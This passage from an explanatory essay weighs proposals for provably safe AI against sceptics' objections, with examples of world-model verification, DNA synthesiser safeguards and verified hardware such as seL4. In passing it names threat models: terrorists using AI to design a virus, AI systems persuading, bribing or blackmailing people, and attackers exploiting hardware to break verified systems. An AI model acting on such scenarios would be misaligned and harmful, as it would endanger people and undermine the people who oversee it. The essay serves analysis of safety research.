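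Dalrymple and colleagues make a good case that the physical rules can be written down. They argue that current physical theories are completely accurate within certain domains, and that the unsolved parts, such as quantum gravity, seem irrelevant to today's AI systems. A specification could require the system to stay inside those domains. But these laws are of little use to a verifier that cannot calculate their consequences. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has tens of trillions of more complicated cells.

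The paper largely agrees with the sceptics about the data. It notes in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation. The paper would handle this with cautious estimates of uncertainty. That is reasonable engineering, but the resulting guarantee is conditional on those estimates.

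They also argue that an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans only in a predictable world, so if such an AI is possible, accurate world models must be too. This is only partly convincing, because an attacker needs just one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a verifier needs a model that is right about every plan it approves. However, the verifier can refuse any plan it cannot model. Those refusals would rule out little of a battery planner's useful work but much of a general assistant's.

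Hatfield-Dodds objects instead that a world model moves the problem without solving it, because someone then has to convince him that the model matches reality and that the verification is sound. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why each failure would or would not happen.

Hatfield-Dodds is right that the assumption doesn't go away, but moving a problem can make it easier. In the battery example, the question changes from whether the network is safe to whether the real draw ever differs from the plan by more than 10%, which an engineer can answer with a meter. The answer also applies to every later network that plans for the same battery. Dalrymple and colleagues add that regulators and the public can challenge a written assumption. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is much stronger for a chatbot, where the new question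 is how millions of readers will use what they read. That is no easier to answer than the original question, and threat modelling would probably be a better use of the time.

### Proving that DNA is safe

Both sides have used machines that make DNA to order as a test case. Tegmark and Omohundro consider a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a deadly virus and hire a laboratory to make it. They propose safeguards at several points, including design software that produces only designs that are "provably safe for humans" and synthesis machines that do not run without a proof of safety.

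Hatfield-Dodds said that proving a sequence "safe for humans" would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He pointed out that biologists still can't account for all the DNA in the human body, and that the proof would also have to deal with quantum chemistry. His objection to the proposal as worded in 2023 is hard to answer, because "safe for humans" is a claim about everything a sequence might do in any body, and nobody has a model from which to prove it.

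The 2024 paper also contains a much narrower proposal, for synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". The specification might be that the machine never produces a sequence that matches an entry on a fixed list. This is a property of the machine and its software, like the rule about email addresses. Existing methods could verify the matching program, but the proof would also have to cover the hardware that carries out its decisions. The proof would not require simulating a human body, so critics who demand such a simulation are objecting only to the broader claim.

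But the narrow proof relies on whoever writes the list to identify the dangerous sequences, so it gives no protection against one that nobody has listed. A stricter machine could make only sequences that experts have approved, which would block new threats along with most new research. The paper's own worked example is closer to the broad version. In it, an AI system has to verify that the risk from any given sequence stays below a cautious limit, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Such a model would be very valuable, but a limit calculated from it would be a scientific estimate, and a correct proof could not make that estimate more reliable than the biology behind it.

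### Systems designed to be provable

Omohundro's general answer to the sceptics is that people can design systems to be provably safe, so nobody has to prove things about arbitrary systems. He and Tegmark propose hardware that checks a formal condition before it lets a device act, and sensors that detect tampering and erase secret keys. They also call for research on designing hardware that is easier to inspect and verify. The seL4 kernel is good evidence for this approach, since its programmers wrote it with a proof in mind. Ammann notes that it withstood a team of attackers who tried to break into real systems that used it, including a helicopter.

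The argument works where a designer controls both the system and the meaning of its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro's example of an easy specification is that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Even this specification allows some break-ins, because a thief who tricks an employee into giving up a password has valid credentials. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, and in response they propose rules that leave small groups with less power.

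There is a further gap between a physical device and its mathematical model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs covered only by assumption. Tegmark and Omohundro list bounding this gap as an open challenge.

A proof that a program will never damage any other system would have to cover every machine the program can reach, including undiscovered faults that its designer cannot control, whereas a proof that it resists every attack of a stated kind concerns only the program itself. Most fears about advanced AI are about damage to other systems. Verified infrastructure addresses these fears by making those systems harder to damage.

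Omohundro's answer does not apply to things nobody designed, such as the human body, the readers of a chatbot's answers, or the weights that come out of unconstrained training. Extracting verified code from a network would get around this for the weights, if it worked at scale. A specification that mentions the human body or a chatbot's readers would still need a model of them that somebody has checked against the real world.
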